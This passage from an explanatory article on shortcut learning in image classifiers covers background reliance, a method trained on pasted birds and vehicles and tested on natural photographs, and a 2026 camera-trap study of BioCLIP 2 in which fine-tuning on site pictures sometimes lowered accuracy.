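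Of the 91 pairs of classifiers, 79 differed reliably in accuracy over all combinations of object and background, and none of these pairs reliably reversed order on the hardest combination. Accuracy on that combination also remained closely correlated with ImageNet accuracy, so the correlation known as accuracy on the line can hold even when a change of background substantially lowers accuracy. But Li compared general-purpose classifiers, which differ widely in overall ability. Remedies for shortcuts are often tested on the same network and differ much less, so their ranking can change more easily.

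### From pasted birds to natural photographs

As with AutoBackSwap, a method may score well on pasted birds partly because it trains the network on pasted images. The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains a network to represent a pasted bird in the same way on any background. The paper also tested whether this helps with natural photographs, using two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal: bramblings and bulbuls, and ptarmigans and prairie chickens.

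The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent for SigLIP 2, which compared pictures with the class names and had no further training on either task.

| Test | Untreated network | After training on pasted birds |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pasted | 50.9 | 59.1 |
| Brambling or bulbul, natural photographs | 36.3 | 56.7 |

The benefit carried over to natural photographs, and for this pair it was larger there than on Waterbirds. But the final accuracy of 56.7% is not much better than guessing between two birds. The scores above 90% on Waterbirds came from a linear classifier that had also trained on Waterbirds, so they do not show how well the same network would do on natural photographs without that training.

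The researchers repeated the test with a network trained on pasted vehicles. They fitted a linear classifier to natural photographs from NICO++ in which every car was on grass and every truck was on water. Worst-group accuracy for cars and trucks was 30 points higher than with the untreated network, even though the pasted vehicles included no trucks. This is good evidence that the method reduces reliance on backgrounds more generally.

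Yet a score on images of pasted birds alone can mislead. The variant of the method with arbitrary targets did nearly as well as the full method on those images but failed on real-world pictures, so a developer would have needed natural photographs to tell the two apart.

### Camera traps in 2026

Camera traps provided the first careful measurements of the problem in 2018, and they have now been used for a much larger test. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled pictures from 546 cameras in 17 datasets, each covering at least six months. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures and names of a vast number of species, without further training on images from these sites. They gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera and a crop around each animal that included some background.

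Averaged over species, accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others, so a single average would be a poor guide to accuracy at any particular site. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 error rates, because a list of likely species makes the task easier.

The obvious remedy is to train the model further on labelled pictures from the site. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras, always testing on pictures taken later than the training pictures. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The adjusted method changes only a few weights and compensates for some species having more pictures than others.

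| Training on the site's pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Ordinary further training on all earlier pictures | 53.2 |
| Adjusted training on all earlier pictures | 82.2 |
| Adjusted training on pictures from every period, including later ones | 90.4 |

Ordinary further training made the model much worse, even though the camera had not moved. Vegetation, light and weather change with the seasons, but so does the mix of species, and many species appear only rarely. On average, the two most common species at a camera account for about 71% of its pictures. Even when the training pictures came from every period, ordinary further training gave worse results than no further training at 214 of the 546 cameras. With the adjusted method, this number fell to 72.

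Cows-and-camels benchmarks usually change the background and keep the animals similar. At a real camera, the scenery, the species and the number of examples change together, so a method that removes only the reliance on the background can solve only part of the problem. Jeon and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether the untrained model will be good enough at a new site before anyone labels pictures from it. The model's confidence was only moderately related to its accuracy, and at many cameras it was misleading.
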